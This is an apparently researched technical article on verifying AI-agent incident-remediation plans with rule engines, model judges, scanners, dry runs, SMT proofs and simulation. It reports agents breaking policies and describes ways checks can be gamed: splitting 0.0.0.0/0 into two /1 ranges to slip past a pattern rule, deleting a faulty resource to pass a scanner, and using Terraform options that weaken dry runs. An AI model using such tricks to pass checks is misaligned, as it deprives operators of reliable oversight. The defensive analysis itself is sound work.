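Barbieri and colleagues tested their checker on 200 closed incidents from one financial-sector organisation's security operations centre. They gave each incident to two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and asked for a plan drawn from five actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a computer, reset administrators' passwords, block an outgoing address, and restore a computer. Each model planned each incident twice, once with the text of the rules in its prompt and once without, which gave 800 plans. For comparison, the researchers translated the tasks human analysts had recorded for the same incidents into the same five actions.

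| Who wrote the plan | Plans with a violation, no rule text | Plans with a violation, rule text added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |
| Human analysts | 0% | – |

Adding the rules helped GPT-5.2 slightly but made Claude much worse. The checker then removed 466 unapproved actions from the 800 plans. According to Barbieri and colleagues, it removed nothing useful, because every plan still contained as many of the analysts' actions as before.

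These figures depend on what the study counted as a violation. The incident records contained no approvals for restoring computers, so every plan that proposed it broke a rule, even though the plan was only a suggestion to an analyst. A model could return only a list of actions, so it couldn't write "restore this computer if the manager agrees". Claude's 87% therefore mostly reflects how often it suggested restoring a computer, which rose from 65 incidents to 173 when the researchers added the rules. The study doesn't establish why, but naming the action in the rules may have made Claude more likely to suggest it. Both versions of the prompt also marked which actions needed approval, so the models had some of the policy even without the rule text.

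The analysts' perfect record is also weaker evidence of compliance than it seems. None of their recorded plans included restoring a computer, so they could not break the rule about restoring. They isolated computers in 191 incidents, and the study counted those isolations as approved because of how it translated the analysts' tasks. It did not check approval logs, so the real rate of unapproved isolations is unknown.

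The claim that the checker removed nothing useful has the same weakness. Of the 466 removed actions, 431 were restorations, which no analyst's plan contained. The other 35 were isolations, and the models proposed exactly 35 isolations that the analysts had not made. Removing these actions could hardly have reduced the overlap with the analysts' plans. The data don't show whether any of the 431 restorations would have helped. The checker can instead hold an unapproved action for a person to decide, which avoids this problem but leaves more to review. With that setting and the rule text, the analysts had also taken 67% of the actions Claude proposed, compared with 93% after removal.

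Only the approval rules were ever triggered. No incident included the remote command line that would have triggered the mandatory rule, and no plan restored a computer before collecting evidence. Barbieri and colleagues tested the other repairs with 14 actions and 18 candidate rules, but kept that test separate from the models' results.

The study's best-supported finding is that the same policy text had opposite effects on two models. Three reruns each produced between 422 and 435 restorations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A team that puts its rules in the prompt can't assume that compliance will improve, and would have to remeasure the effect whenever it changed models.

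### Prompt, judge or rule engine

A policy usually goes in the planning model's prompt, in the prompt of another model that judges each plan or action, or in a fixed rule engine. Barbieri and colleagues chose a rule engine because it returns the same verdict for the same plan and records which rule each plan broke. A judging model also gives verdicts, but its behaviour can change.

He and colleagues compared the designs on 50 airline customer-service tasks, running each task five times with GPT-5.4-mini.

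| Design | Tasks with no violation | Tasks completed with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 65% | 35% |
| Prompt, plus a model judging each action | 74% | 38% |
| Prompt, plus fixed rules checked before each action | 91% | 48% |
| *Soteria*: plan verified first, then fixed rules before each action | 100% | 51% |

*Soteria*'s 100% is close to guaranteed, because *Soteria* scored the agents with the same rules it enforces. It completed more tasks than the other rule-based system, but the difference is within the margin of error. The gap between the judge and the fixed rules is more informative, although it was measured on refunds and cancellations rather than repairs to computer systems.

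In a further experiment, He and colleagues checked plans in advance but did not check the agents' actions during execution. GPT-5.4-mini still broke a rule in 20% of the tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 42%. A few plans had not passed verification, and the agents could also depart from those that had. When a monitor applied the rules again before each action, violations fell to zero for both models. Approving a compliant plan therefore has limited value unless the rules are also enforced while the agent acts.

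Rule engines miss dangers that their writers didn't foresee. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The rules missed 13.4% of 560 harmful actions overall. They missed 52.9% on a collection they had not been written for, covering cloud permissions, databases and infrastructure as code. Typed actions would make the matching easier, but rule writers would still have to think of each danger.

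Judges do better than fixed rules when the harm depends on an action's purpose. On a test set made up mainly of such cases, *AgentTrust* (2026) reports 48% accuracy for fixed rules and about 84% for four different judges. Judges also raise more false alarms. An earlier paper on the same tool, *AgentTrust* (2026), found that adding a judge to the rules raised the share of harmless actions flagged from 2.3% to 9.0% on one test set. The flagged actions included copying files to a test server and updating a system that no customer used. Operations teams do such things routinely, so they would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

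The choice of design may matter less when the planning model is good. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested four models on 20 faults in a simulated chemical plant. With three of the models, the plant shut down in five to eight cases whether there was a judge, fixed rules or neither. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, it shut down in 13 cases without a check, 15 with a judge and 7 with fixed rules. The rules required the model to fill in a structured record of its evidence, which may have improved its choices as much as the checking did. Each case ran only once, so small differences mean little.

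Yang's results suggest that combining rules with a judge catches more harmful actions than using two judges. If two checkers made mistakes independently, the share of harmful actions that both missed would be the product of their separate miss rates. One judge missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. Together with the rules, it missed 7 of the 560, or 1.3%, which is close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independence predicts that both would miss 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%. They tended to fail on the same actions, partly because some actions are hard for any model to judge. These rates count an action as caught if a checker referred it to a person, and nobody was trying to evade the checkers.

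*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends that a model's approval never override a fixed rule's rejection. For step D, a model judge could object that the queue contains paid orders, even though no rule mentions them, but it could not approve the step without a backup.

### How well language models check plans

Early tests suggested that models used as judges could not tell good plans from bad ones. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write and then check plans for Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. They compared its verdicts with those of VAL, the program that checks plans against formal descriptions. GPT-4 approved 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. When VAL checked the plans and GPT-4 revised them in response, the system solved 88 of 100 puzzles,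 compared with 55 when GPT-4 checked itself. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that letting a model criticise and revise its own answers often gave worse results than accepting its first guess. In *ACPBench* (2024), a set of questions about planning, GPT-4o did worst on questions about whether a plan was valid, answering 52.5% correctly.

Part of the trouble was how researchers asked models to check plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Pro to go through a plan one action at a time, check the action's preconditions and write down the resulting state, as VAL does. With repeated criticism and revision, and a vote among five critiques each time, the share of Blocksworld puzzles solved rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. With feedback from VAL instead, it reached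 91.5%. On a larger version of the puzzle, almost all the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the description of the actions and the step-by-step instructions from the critic's prompt. Most of the remaining errors were invalid plans that the model accepted, which are more dangerous in a repair than valid plans it rejects.

That study used models from October 2024, and newer ones are far stronger. According to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), the best models can write valid plans of several hundred steps and outperform a leading planning program on hard problems. Checking plans is a different skill, but results there have improved too. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues had GPT-5 translate plans into a formal notation, which another program then checked. This method had an F1 score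 of 96.3% on a simplified set of planning problems. The translations were almost always grammatical but sometimes changed the plan's meaning.

These tests all supply a complete description of the starting state and every action, which operations teams rarely have. Results on tasks closer to their work are less encouraging. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested a tool that uses a model to assess each action before an agent takes it and lets the agent revise its plan if the action is blocked. Across 400 scenarios and four models, the rate of unsafe actions fell from 10.6% to 7.1%. It fell from 21.5% to 10.5% for file and database work, but only from 21.5% to 16.5% for system administration, the category closest to remediation, so more than three-quarters of the unsafe actions there still went ahead. Verma and colleagues make the tool and so have a reason to present it well,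 but they still recommend human review of high-risk actions in system administration.

A judge's verdict can also depend on how the policy is worded. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded policies without changing their meaning. This changed up to 9.1% of the verdicts, beyond the judges' normal variation, including some on cases with a clear right answer. A team that uses a judge should therefore keep its policy wording fixed and retest the judge after any edit.

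### Compliant plans that don't work

A plan can follow every rule and still not fix the problem. He and colleagues also tested *Soteria* on 43 tasks involving command lines, files and documents, which are closer to operations work than airline bookings are. With *Soteria* enforcing the rules, Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed all of them in every run but completed only 18.6% of the tasks. Without enforcement, it completed 30.2% but broke a rule in more than half of those.

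The incidents in *SOCpilot* show that a plan can comply with the rules and still be incomplete. Analysts had reset administrators' passwords in 191 of the 200 incidents. The models wrote four plans for each of those 191 incidents, and 515 of the 764 plans left out the reset. The checker did not flag these omissions because no rule required a reset. A mandatory rule would have caught them, but somebody would first have had to realise the rule was needed. Vyas and Mercangöz make the same point about their own rules, which check whether an action complies with the written policy but not whether the policy is right.

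Step D would comply with the shop's rules if it had a backup and an approval. The paid orders would then be saved in a backup file, but customers would still be waiting for their goods because no step in the plan puts the orders back in the queue. Step A breaks none of the rules, even in its original form. Returning a service to its previous version is routine, and many teams allow it without approval. Checking only the plan against rules cannot show that the old version no longer works with the database.

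## Checking configuration changes with scanners, dry runs and proofs

Policy rules apply to a plan's list of actions, but many actions take effect through an edited configuration file, which gives a checker more to work with. In Terraform, step C of the shop's plan might add this block:

```
resource "aws_security_group_rule" "checkout_to_db" {
  type              = "ingress"
  protocol          = "tcp"
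  from_port         = 5432
  to_port           = 5432
  cidr_blocks       = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  security_group_id = aws_security_group.orders_db.id
}
```

The block lets traffic from any IPv4 address reach the database's port. Before applying it, a team can parse the file, scan it for known faults, do a dry run, or try to prove that the change does not violate an invariant. These checks are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

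### Parsing and validation

A parser accepts any file that follows the grammar of its language, so it catches errors such as a missing bracket but little else. The block above parses. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) had three language models repair faulty configuration files. All 450 Terraform repairs parsed, but at least half of the repairs that the models wrote in a single attempt failed a later check.

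Terraform's "validate" command also checks that the parts of a configuration are consistent with each other. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) sorted the errors this command found in configurations written by language models. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 mostly failed by referring to resources they had not declared. The block above would fail the same way if no file declared "orders_db". GPT-5.4 also made an encryption key and a log group depend on each other, so Terraform had no order in which to build them. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, used syntax that newer versions of Terraform's AWS plug-in no longer accept. Such errors can delay recovery during an outage but do no other damage, because the command finds them before anything changes.

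### Security scanners

A scanner compares a file with a list of known faults. Chauhan used the scanner Checkov to measure how well models repair the faults it finds. The 70 test files came from Checkov's own test suite, and each broke a different rule. Fifty were Terraform files and 20 were for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of servers. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick each tried to repair every file in three ways, for a total of 630 runs.

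Chauhan counts a repaired file *A′* as a verified fix of the original file *A*, for a scanner finding *v*, if it passes three gates:

VF(*A*, *A′*, *v*) = V₁(*A′*) ∧ V₂(*A′*, *v*) ∧ V₃(*A*, *A′*)

V₁ requires the repaired file to parse. V₂ requires that Checkov no longer report a violation of the rule that *v* broke. V₃ requires that the repaired file break no rule that the original obeyed. Chauhan also measured how many lines each repair changed, but set no limit on that number.

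In the simplest method, the model received the file and a general instruction to fix the security fault. In another, the prompt also named the broken rule and the affected resource, and the model had to answer in a fixed format. The last method began with this detailed prompt, but if a gate failed, the model was given its failed attempt and Checkov's output and could retry up to twice. The table gives the share of the 50 Terraform files that each model fixed.

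| Model | General instruction | Rule named | Rule named, up to two retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

The Kubernetes files were easier. Both Claude models fixed all 20 with every method, while Maverick fixed 45% with the general instruction, 95% when the prompt named the rule, and all of them with retries. One of Maverick's Kubernetes repairs was the only file in the study that didn't parse.

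One of the Terraform files described a server with an unencrypted disk. Sonnet's repair turned off the server's public internet address but left the disk unencrypted. The file parsed, and the change looked like a security improvement, so a hurried reviewer could easily have approved it. V₂ caught the mistake because Checkov still reported the unencrypted disk. With that feedback, Sonnet added the encryption setting on its second attempt. The wrong repair would also have cut off any customers using the public address, and none of the gates tests for that.

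Most of the improvement came from the first retry. Opus fixed 17 Terraform files on its first attempt, 28 more on its second and only one on its third. The largest gain was on files that exposed something to the public, as step C does. Across the three models, 3 of 18 attempts at these files succeeded with the general instruction, compared with 17 of 18 when retries were available.

Chauhan concludes that verification matters more than model capability, because Maverick with retries fixed more Terraform files than Opus did with the general instruction. That comparison is uneven, since the general instruction didn't name the fault to remove. Comparing Opus with and without retries is fairer. When the prompt named the rule, retries raised its success rate from 34% to 92%.

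Checkov both guided the retries and scored them, which weakens even that result. The 92% measures how often Opus's edits passed Checkov after Opus had read Checkov's findings. Any edit that clears a finding counts as a repair, whether or not it makes the system safer. Chauhan suggests adding other scanners and human reviewers in future work, and either would make the score less dependent on Checkov.

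V₃ also compares only the names of the broken rules. If the shop's file already opens one port to the whole internet, Checkov's rule against open ports is on the list before the repair, so step C can open a second port without adding a name. Counting by file can also reject a good repair. In two of the test files, Checkov kept reporting the rule after the repair because another resource in the same file also broke it.

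Under the stated definitions, a model could even pass by deleting the faulty resource. For example, removing a server with an unencrypted disk from the file also removes the violation, and the file still parses and may break no new rule. Chauhan reports no such case, but on a live system, Terraform would destroy the real server if its block were deleted.

A clean scan therefore shows only that the scanner's rules found nothing. *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning*, a paper from Amazon, warns that tools that match patterns in access policies miss real risks and raise false alarms. The rules can also contain mistakes. *ControlsDSL*, also from Amazon, explains that cloud providers usually write compliance checks as ordinary programs, which are hard to test exhaustively.

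Step C would fail a rule that searches for the text "0.0.0.0/0". An agent could get past that rule by listing 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1 instead, which together cover the same addresses.

### Dry runs

A dry run also uses data from the live system. According to *terraform plan command*, the documentation from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, the command reads the current state of the real resources, compares it with the configuration, and lists the actions that would make them match, without carrying them out. For step C, the list would contain one new firewall rule with its address range. If a model had tried to fix a server by deleting it from the file, the list would show that Terraform was about to destroy the server. Terraform can also produce its output in a machine-readable format, so a gate could refuse any plan that destroys a database.

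The list describes the system at one moment. HashiCorp warns that changes made before the plan is applied can alter its final effect, and advises checking again before applying it. By default, the "apply" command generates a new plan, which may differ from the one a reviewer saw. A team can avoid this by saving the reviewed plan to a file and executing that file. But the saved plan may contain passwords in readable form, so attaching it to a review bundle could expose them.

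Some Terraform options make a dry run less informative. One skips refreshing Terraform's record of the real resources, which is faster but ignores changes made outside Terraform. Another limits the plan to chosen resources and their dependencies, and HashiCorp recommends it only in exceptional circumstances. An agent might use either to save time, so the gate should check which options the agent used to produce the plan.

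Some values don't exist until the change happens. Cloud Posse, a consultancy, gives the example of a plan that creates a server and adds it to a load balancer, which shares traffic among servers. Terraform can't know the new server's address in advance. HashiCorp's sample output marks such values "(known after apply)". When Terraform updates a resource, HashiCorp requires the resulting values to match the planned ones, so a reviewer can rely on a value that appears in the plan, but has no such assurance about one that is still unknown. If step C took its address range from a server created in the same plan, the plan wouldn't show the range, which is what the reviewer most needs to see.

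Kubernetes offers a dry run that goes further into the live system. According to *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019), the cluster processes the request almost as usual. It fills in default values, validates the result and runs the organisation's admission checks, which can alter or reject a request. It then returns the finished object without storing it. Some admission checks call outside programs that might change something. Under *KEP-576*, the design document for the feature, the cluster therefore rejects a dry run if any such program hasn't declared support for dry runs.

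According to the documentation of Knative, a system that runs on top of Kubernetes, this kind of dry run tests quotas and permissions but doesn't start programs, trigger the automatic processes that would normally act on the new object, or contact external systems. If the shop ran checkout on Kubernetes, a dry run of step A could accept the return to release 41. The dry run wouldn't start release 41, so nobody would see that it can't save orders.

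Checks on the other steps have similar gaps. A Terraform dry run of step B would show the connection limit rising from 200 to 400, but not the warehouse losing its connections. Step D wouldn't appear in the dry run, because Terraform files describe the queue but not the messages in it. Finding effects on running services requires a rehearsal or a simulation.

### When accepted configurations fail

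A cloud provider can also reject a change that looked correct. Qiu, Kon and colleagues, in *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs*, trace many such failures to a gap between what the configuration language checks and what the cloud requires. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a file that names an outdated machine image, the template from which the cloud builds a server. The file passes a check of its text and fails only when the cloud tries to build the server.

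That paper's system, IaCGen, checks the format of a generated file, compares it with the provider's schema and then deploys it. According to tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog, six leading models succeeded on 20% to 30% of the tasks at the first attempt. Chauhan reports that with feedback from each failure, success rose to 54.6% to 91.6% within ten attempts. These rates count failures at every stage, so they don't show how many files passed the earlier checks and failed only on deployment. They also come from 2025, and current models probably do better.

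A configuration can deploy successfully without doing what the user wanted. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) reports that IaCGen's scores for matching the user's intent and for security stayed far below its rate of successful deployment. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) separates technical errors from intent errors, where valid Terraform doesn't meet the user's requirements. The intent errors included 12 cases of a missing necessary resource and 6 of the right resource with the wrong settings.

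A real deployment is a strong test of a new system, but a team should check a repair before deploying it to production. The team can deploy the repair to a test account first. Success there is weaker evidence of how the repair will behave in production, because the test account may have different quotas, data and neighbouring services.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A proof can cover every packet or request that a rule could apply to. The tool translates the rule and the requirement into logical formulas, then checks whether any packet or request could satisfy the rule while violating the requirement. A program called an SMT solver does this check for formulas about numbers, text and strings of bits. It either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

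Step C is small enough to work by hand. An IPv4 address consists of 32 bits, and a range such as 10.20.4.0/24 contains every address with the same first 24 bits as 10.20.4.0. To test whether an address *x* is in the range, we set its last 8 bits to zero and compare the result with 10.20.4.0. The operation "&" does this with a mask that has a 1 for each bit to keep. Suppose that checkout's servers use this range and that only they should reach the database. In hexadecimal, 10.20.4.0 is 0A140400, so the requirement is:

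Intended(*x*): (*x* & FFFFFF00) = 0A140400

The range in step C, 0.0.0.0/0, keeps no bits at all:

Allowed(*x*): (*x* & 00000000) = 00000000

This is true of every address. The question for the solver is whether any *x* satisfies

Allowed(*x*) ∧ ¬Intended(*x*)

The solver would return a counterexample such as 203.0.113.7. In hexadecimal this address is CB007107, and applying the requirement's mask gives CB007100, which differs from 0A140400. Splitting the range into two halves makes no difference, because the condition becomes "the first bit is 0 or the first bit is 1", which is also true of every address.

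Suppose the agent now narrows the range to 10.20.0.0/16, the shop's whole internal network. A scanner looking for public exposure would find nothing wrong. The new condition is

Allowed(*x*): (*x* & FFFF0000) = 0A140000

and the solver needs an address that begins with 10.20 but whose third number isn't 4. One such address is 10.20.9.17, which might belong to a laptop in the office. The range admits 65,536 addresses, of which 65,280 are not checkout's. If the agent narrows the range again to 10.20.4.0/24, Allowed and Intended become the same formula. No address can satisfy a formula and its negation, so the solver reports that no counterexample exists.

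A proof's result depends on the requirement it checks. The shop's written invariant was that the database must never be reachable from the internet, and the range 10.20.0.0/16 satisfies it because those addresses are internal. A proof closes only the evaluation gap, so it can't show that the shop should have written a stricter invariant.

A firewall that admits nobody would also pass, since it lets in no address outside checkout's range, just as deleting a faulty resource would satisfy a scanner. A second proof, that no address satisfies Intended(*x*) ∧ ¬Allowed(*x*), closes this loophole. Together, the two proofs show that the rule admits all of checkout's addresses and no others.

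### Proofs about access policies

Amazon uses this method to check who can access data and services in its cloud. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described its tool Zelkova in 2018. As in Cedar, an AWS policy grants a request if at least one "allow" statement matches and no "deny" statement does:

(allow₁ ∨ allow₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(deny₁ ∨ deny₂ ∨ …)

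Zelkova translates each statement into a formula about the requester, the action, the resource and any further conditions, such as the source address. It encodes address ranges with masks, as in the calculation for step C. To check a policy against a requirement, it tests whether the requirement allows every request that the policy allows.

One Zelkova example contains an error that a careful reader could miss. A policy lets anyone send messages to a queue if the message comes from one named topic. A second version adds the prefix "ForAllValues" to the condition, which then applies only when the request has a source. Anyone can therefore write to the queue by sending a request without a source. Zelkova correctly marks the first version as closed and the second as open to the world.

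In a sample of one million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. It returned "unknown" when a question contained a construct it couldn't handle or when it ran out of time. Amazon's use has since grown. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that a single solver, cvc5, now handles about a billion calls a day for Amazon, in access-policy analysis and other products.

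The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* builds a simplified version of Zelkova and argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for access policies. That is reasonable for a rule as simple as step C's, since a program that does arithmetic on address ranges would find the fault without a solver. The argument is less convincing for the queue policy, because its danger comes from what a condition means when information is missing.

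Zelkova's built-in checks also depend on how Amazon defines "public". One condition is that a policy allows access from more than a set number of IP addresses (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024, *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*). A policy could stay below that number and still admit far more addresses than its owner intended.

A proof about one policy may not show whether a request will succeed, because AWS combines several policies. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user role called Ace in one account and a store of photos in another. The photo store's policy grants access to Ace's account without naming Ace. If Ace has no policy of its own, AWS refuses the request. If Ace's policy allows access to the photos, AWS grants it, because the account has passed its permission on to Ace.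 Zelkova reports in both cases that the photo store's policy doesn't allow Ace. A check that requires both policies to allow the request would therefore wrongly predict a refusal in the second case.

The tool checks the photo store's policy twice, once with Ace as the requester and once with Ace's account as the requester. Ace gets access only if Ace's own policy allows it and the photo store's policy allows it in at least one of the two checks. In a sample of one million requests, the tool took at most 349 milliseconds for 99% of them.

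The proof's reliability depends on how accurately this model represents AWS's decisions, so Barnett and colleagues compared the model with the software AWS uses to make them. The model and the software agreed on all of about 1,500 test cases, which covered how different types of policy can combine. The tests also revealed two cases missing from AWS's public documentation, and AWS corrected the documentation. The tests did not vary how a single policy might be written, because Barnett and colleagues relied on Zelkova for that part.

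Amazon already uses the tool to check changes to the policies that limit what groups of accounts may do. Before anyone applies a change, the tool tests that the change won't allow forbidden access and won't block access that applications need. A repair that tightens security needs the second test as much as the first, since it can cause an outage by locking out a working service.

### Proofs about whole networks

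The calculation for step C shows that the rule admits a packet from 203.0.113.7. To reach the database, the packet must also be allowed through by the routes and the other firewalls along the way. Batfish, an open-source tool for checking network configurations, takes these into account to determine whether the packet can get there. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) explains how it works.

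Batfish reads the configuration of every router and firewall and simulates how the devices would exchange routes. From this it works out where each device would send each packet, and builds a map that labels each link with the packets that can cross it. To test the shop's invariant, Batfish would start with every packet that could enter from the internet, follow the links, and remove the packets that each link blocks. If any packets reached the database, the invariant would fail, and Batfish would give one as an example.

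Early versions used an SMT solver for this step. In 2018 the developers replaced it with binary decision diagrams, which test a packet's bits one at a time and merge branches that lead to the same result, so a small diagram can represent an enormous set of packets. On one network, the change made verification 12 times faster. Brown and colleagues timed the current version on 11 real networks. The largest had 2,735 devices and nearly 16 million routes. A laptop could analyse it and run 100 queries in five minutes, which is fast enough to use during an incident.

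*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, which introduced Batfish, reports that the tool found many violations in the networks of two universities and that the operators confirmed most of them as mistakes. Brown and colleagues describe an engineer who expected to edit two devices to change a network's connection to the outside world. Repeated checks with Batfish showed that the change required edits to ten.

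Batfish's proofs assume that its model of each device is correct. Brown and colleagues found that most modelling errors came from behaviour that manufacturers don't document, such as what a router does when a setting refers to a filter that nobody has defined. They test the model every day against data from real devices and emulators, but say this doesn't guarantee that the model matches real device behaviour.

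The question also has to be precise. "Hosts in group A should reach hosts in group B" could mean that every host in A must reach every host in B, or only that some host in A must reach some host in B. Even a precise question can produce a useless counterexample, such as a packet with a forged source address that the network should drop, so someone has to judge whether a violation matters.

These checks need the exact change in advance. Brown and colleagues note that in many organisations, no exact version exists until an engineer logs in to the router and enters it. An agent that writes its plan as typed actions or configuration files removes that obstacle.

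### Comparing the network before and after

An invariant about the database doesn't cover most of the network's behaviour, so a repair can satisfy every invariant and still send traffic the wrong way. Listing the correct path for all traffic would solve this, but large networks have too many paths. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes Rela, a tool that compares the network before and after a change. Engineers specify what should change and require everything else to stay the same.

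The main example comes from a large cloud provider whose engineers wanted to move some traffic away from one region. The first attempt had no effect on that traffic because settings elsewhere still gave the old path priority. The second moved it, but a typing error diverted other traffic as well. The third corrected the error, but the engineers then noticed that the original traffic was still passing through part of the region. The fourth attempt worked, three weeks after the first.

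When Xu and colleagues replayed these attempts, Rela reported both faults in the second attempt together. The engineers had found only one while reading through 46 groups of changed paths. With Rela, the third attempt would have been unnecessary. The specification took about ten lines, although the change moved more than 100,000 traffic flows.

Xu and colleagues also wrote specifications for a set of high-risk changes to the same network, which has more than 1,000 routers. Rela's language could fully express the intended effect on traffic for 97% of the changes. For half of the changes, the only requirement was that no traffic should move. Rela checked half of the changes within 93 seconds and 80% within 20 minutes, but the slowest took 150 minutes. These times exclude the 140 minutes needed to simulate the network before and after a change. Rela therefore suits planned maintenance better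 than urgent repairs, unless the network is much smaller. The timing test doesn't show how many faulty changes Rela would catch.

Rela assumes that the simulator predicts paths correctly and that each device treats a packet the same way regardless of earlier packets. Many firewalls don't meet the second assumption. The provider's process also starts from the previous hour's traffic, so a proof covers only those flows and would miss a path that only the shop's monthly reporting job uses.

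The same comparison is simple for a single firewall rule. For step C, the solver would look for an address that the firewall treats differently after the change:

Before(*x*) ≠ After(*x*)

With the original range, it would find addresses all over the internet that the firewall used to block. With the corrected range, it would find none, which shows that the step is unnecessary even though it passes both earlier proofs.

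## Predicting the plan's effects by simulation

Step B of the shop's plan is well formed and permitted, but its restart closes every open connection to the database, including the warehouse's. A team can foresee this only by predicting how the live services will react.

Permitted repairs can also do harm by moving load elsewhere. In an example from *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), moving computing work to other servers overloads their cooling circuit, which can slow down a whole rack. *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) describes a case, based on incidents at a large cloud provider, in which a network link was corrupting about one packet in 100,000. The rule in the provider's troubleshooting guide was to disable such a link if at least half of the switch's uplinks were healthy. In an emulated network, following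 this rule congested the remaining links, and the throughput of the slowest 1% of connections fell to 3.6 megabits per second or less, compared with 14.2 when the faulty link was left in service.

### From a dependency graph to a full copy

Teams can predict such effects in several ways, listed here from the cheapest to the most faithful.

| Method | How it would assess step B | What it can miss |
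|---|---|---|
| Dependency graph | Lists the services that use the database | Whether a short restart would actually disturb them |
| Learned predictor | Estimates the effect from records of earlier repairs | Actions and faults that are rare in the records |
| Replica with stand-in services | Restarts a simulated database and follows the effect on simulated services | Behaviour that the stand-ins don't reproduce |
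| Full test environment | Restarts a copy of the database with the real programs connected to it | Differences from production in data, traffic and scale |

*OpenRASE* (2025) describes the same trade-off among tools for testing networks. Simulators are fast and cheap but may give inaccurate results, while physical testbeds are accurate but expensive and hard to scale up. Emulators, which duplicate the real system's behaviour instead of abstracting from it, fall in between. Cost has shaped research on automated cloud management. Most of the papers surveyed in *An Overview on the Landscape of Self-Adaptive Cloud Design and Operation Patterns* (2025) relied on simulation, and only a minority ran experiments on a real cloud.

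MicroRemed, the benchmark in *E2E-REME* (2026), is an example of a full test environment. It starts a real application made of many small services and injects a fault, such as a memory shortage. It then runs a repair script written by a language model, checks whether the fault is gone, and restores the application to its original state for the next test.

The shop could rehearse its plan in a similar way. Step A would fail on the first test order if the copied database had the current table layout. The rehearsal would be less useful for step C, because a test network is usually cut off from the internet, so nobody outside could reach the exposed database. Step D would also look harmless if the test queue held invented orders that nobody had paid for.

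### Estimating the blast radius

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, which combines a dependency graph with a replica made of stand-in services. A language model reads the diagnosis and proposes several repairs. Each repair restarts a service, drains it of work, shifts its traffic, limits its request rate, or rolls back its configuration. GuardedAct simulates each proposal and decides whether to run it automatically or refer it to a person.

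The stand-ins replay the last five minutes of measurements from the real services. GuardedAct applies the proposed action to one of them and follows the effects through the dependency graph for 60 simulated seconds. It then calculates the action's blast radius:

B(*a*) = Σ w(*s*) · p(*s* | *a*)

The sum covers every service *s* within three hops of the action's target. Cai and colleagues stopped at three because a pilot study found that services further away accounted for less than 2% of the degradation. The weight w(*s*) is the service's request rate, scaled between 0 and 1. The term p(*s* | *a*) is the share of the simulated minute during which the service is degraded. A service counts as degraded if its error rate has risen by more than five percentage points or its 99th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, has risen by more than 50%.

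For step B, suppose that the restart takes 40 seconds and that the warehouse and reporting services are degraded throughout. Each then has p = 40/60. If their weights are 0.6 and 0.15, and we leave out the database itself, the blast radius is

B = 0.6 × 40/60 + 0.15 × 40/60 = 0.5

Checkout adds nothing to the sum, because nearly all its requests are failing already and the restart makes it little worse.

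This measure covers only slow responses and errors. GuardedAct has no action for deleting messages, but if it did, step D would have a blast radius close to zero, because emptying the queue slows no service and causes no errors, even though it destroys paid orders.

### Rollback confidence

GuardedAct next combines the blast radius with a score *r* for how easily each type of action can be undone. The result is the rollback confidence:

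RC(*a*) = 1 − (B(*a*) / B_max) · (1 − *r*(*a*))

B_max is the largest blast radius among the current proposals. By default, an action runs automatically if its RC is at least 0.6. For a restart, *r* is 0.10, so the condition becomes

1 − 0.9 · B/B_max ≥ 0.6

This holds when B/B_max is at most 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. The same calculation gives the limits for the other types.

| Type of action | *r* | Runs unattended if its blast radius is at most |
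|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% of the largest |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% of the largest |
| Traffic shift | 0.30 | 57% of the largest |
| Rate limit | 0.45 | 73% of the largest |
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | any size |

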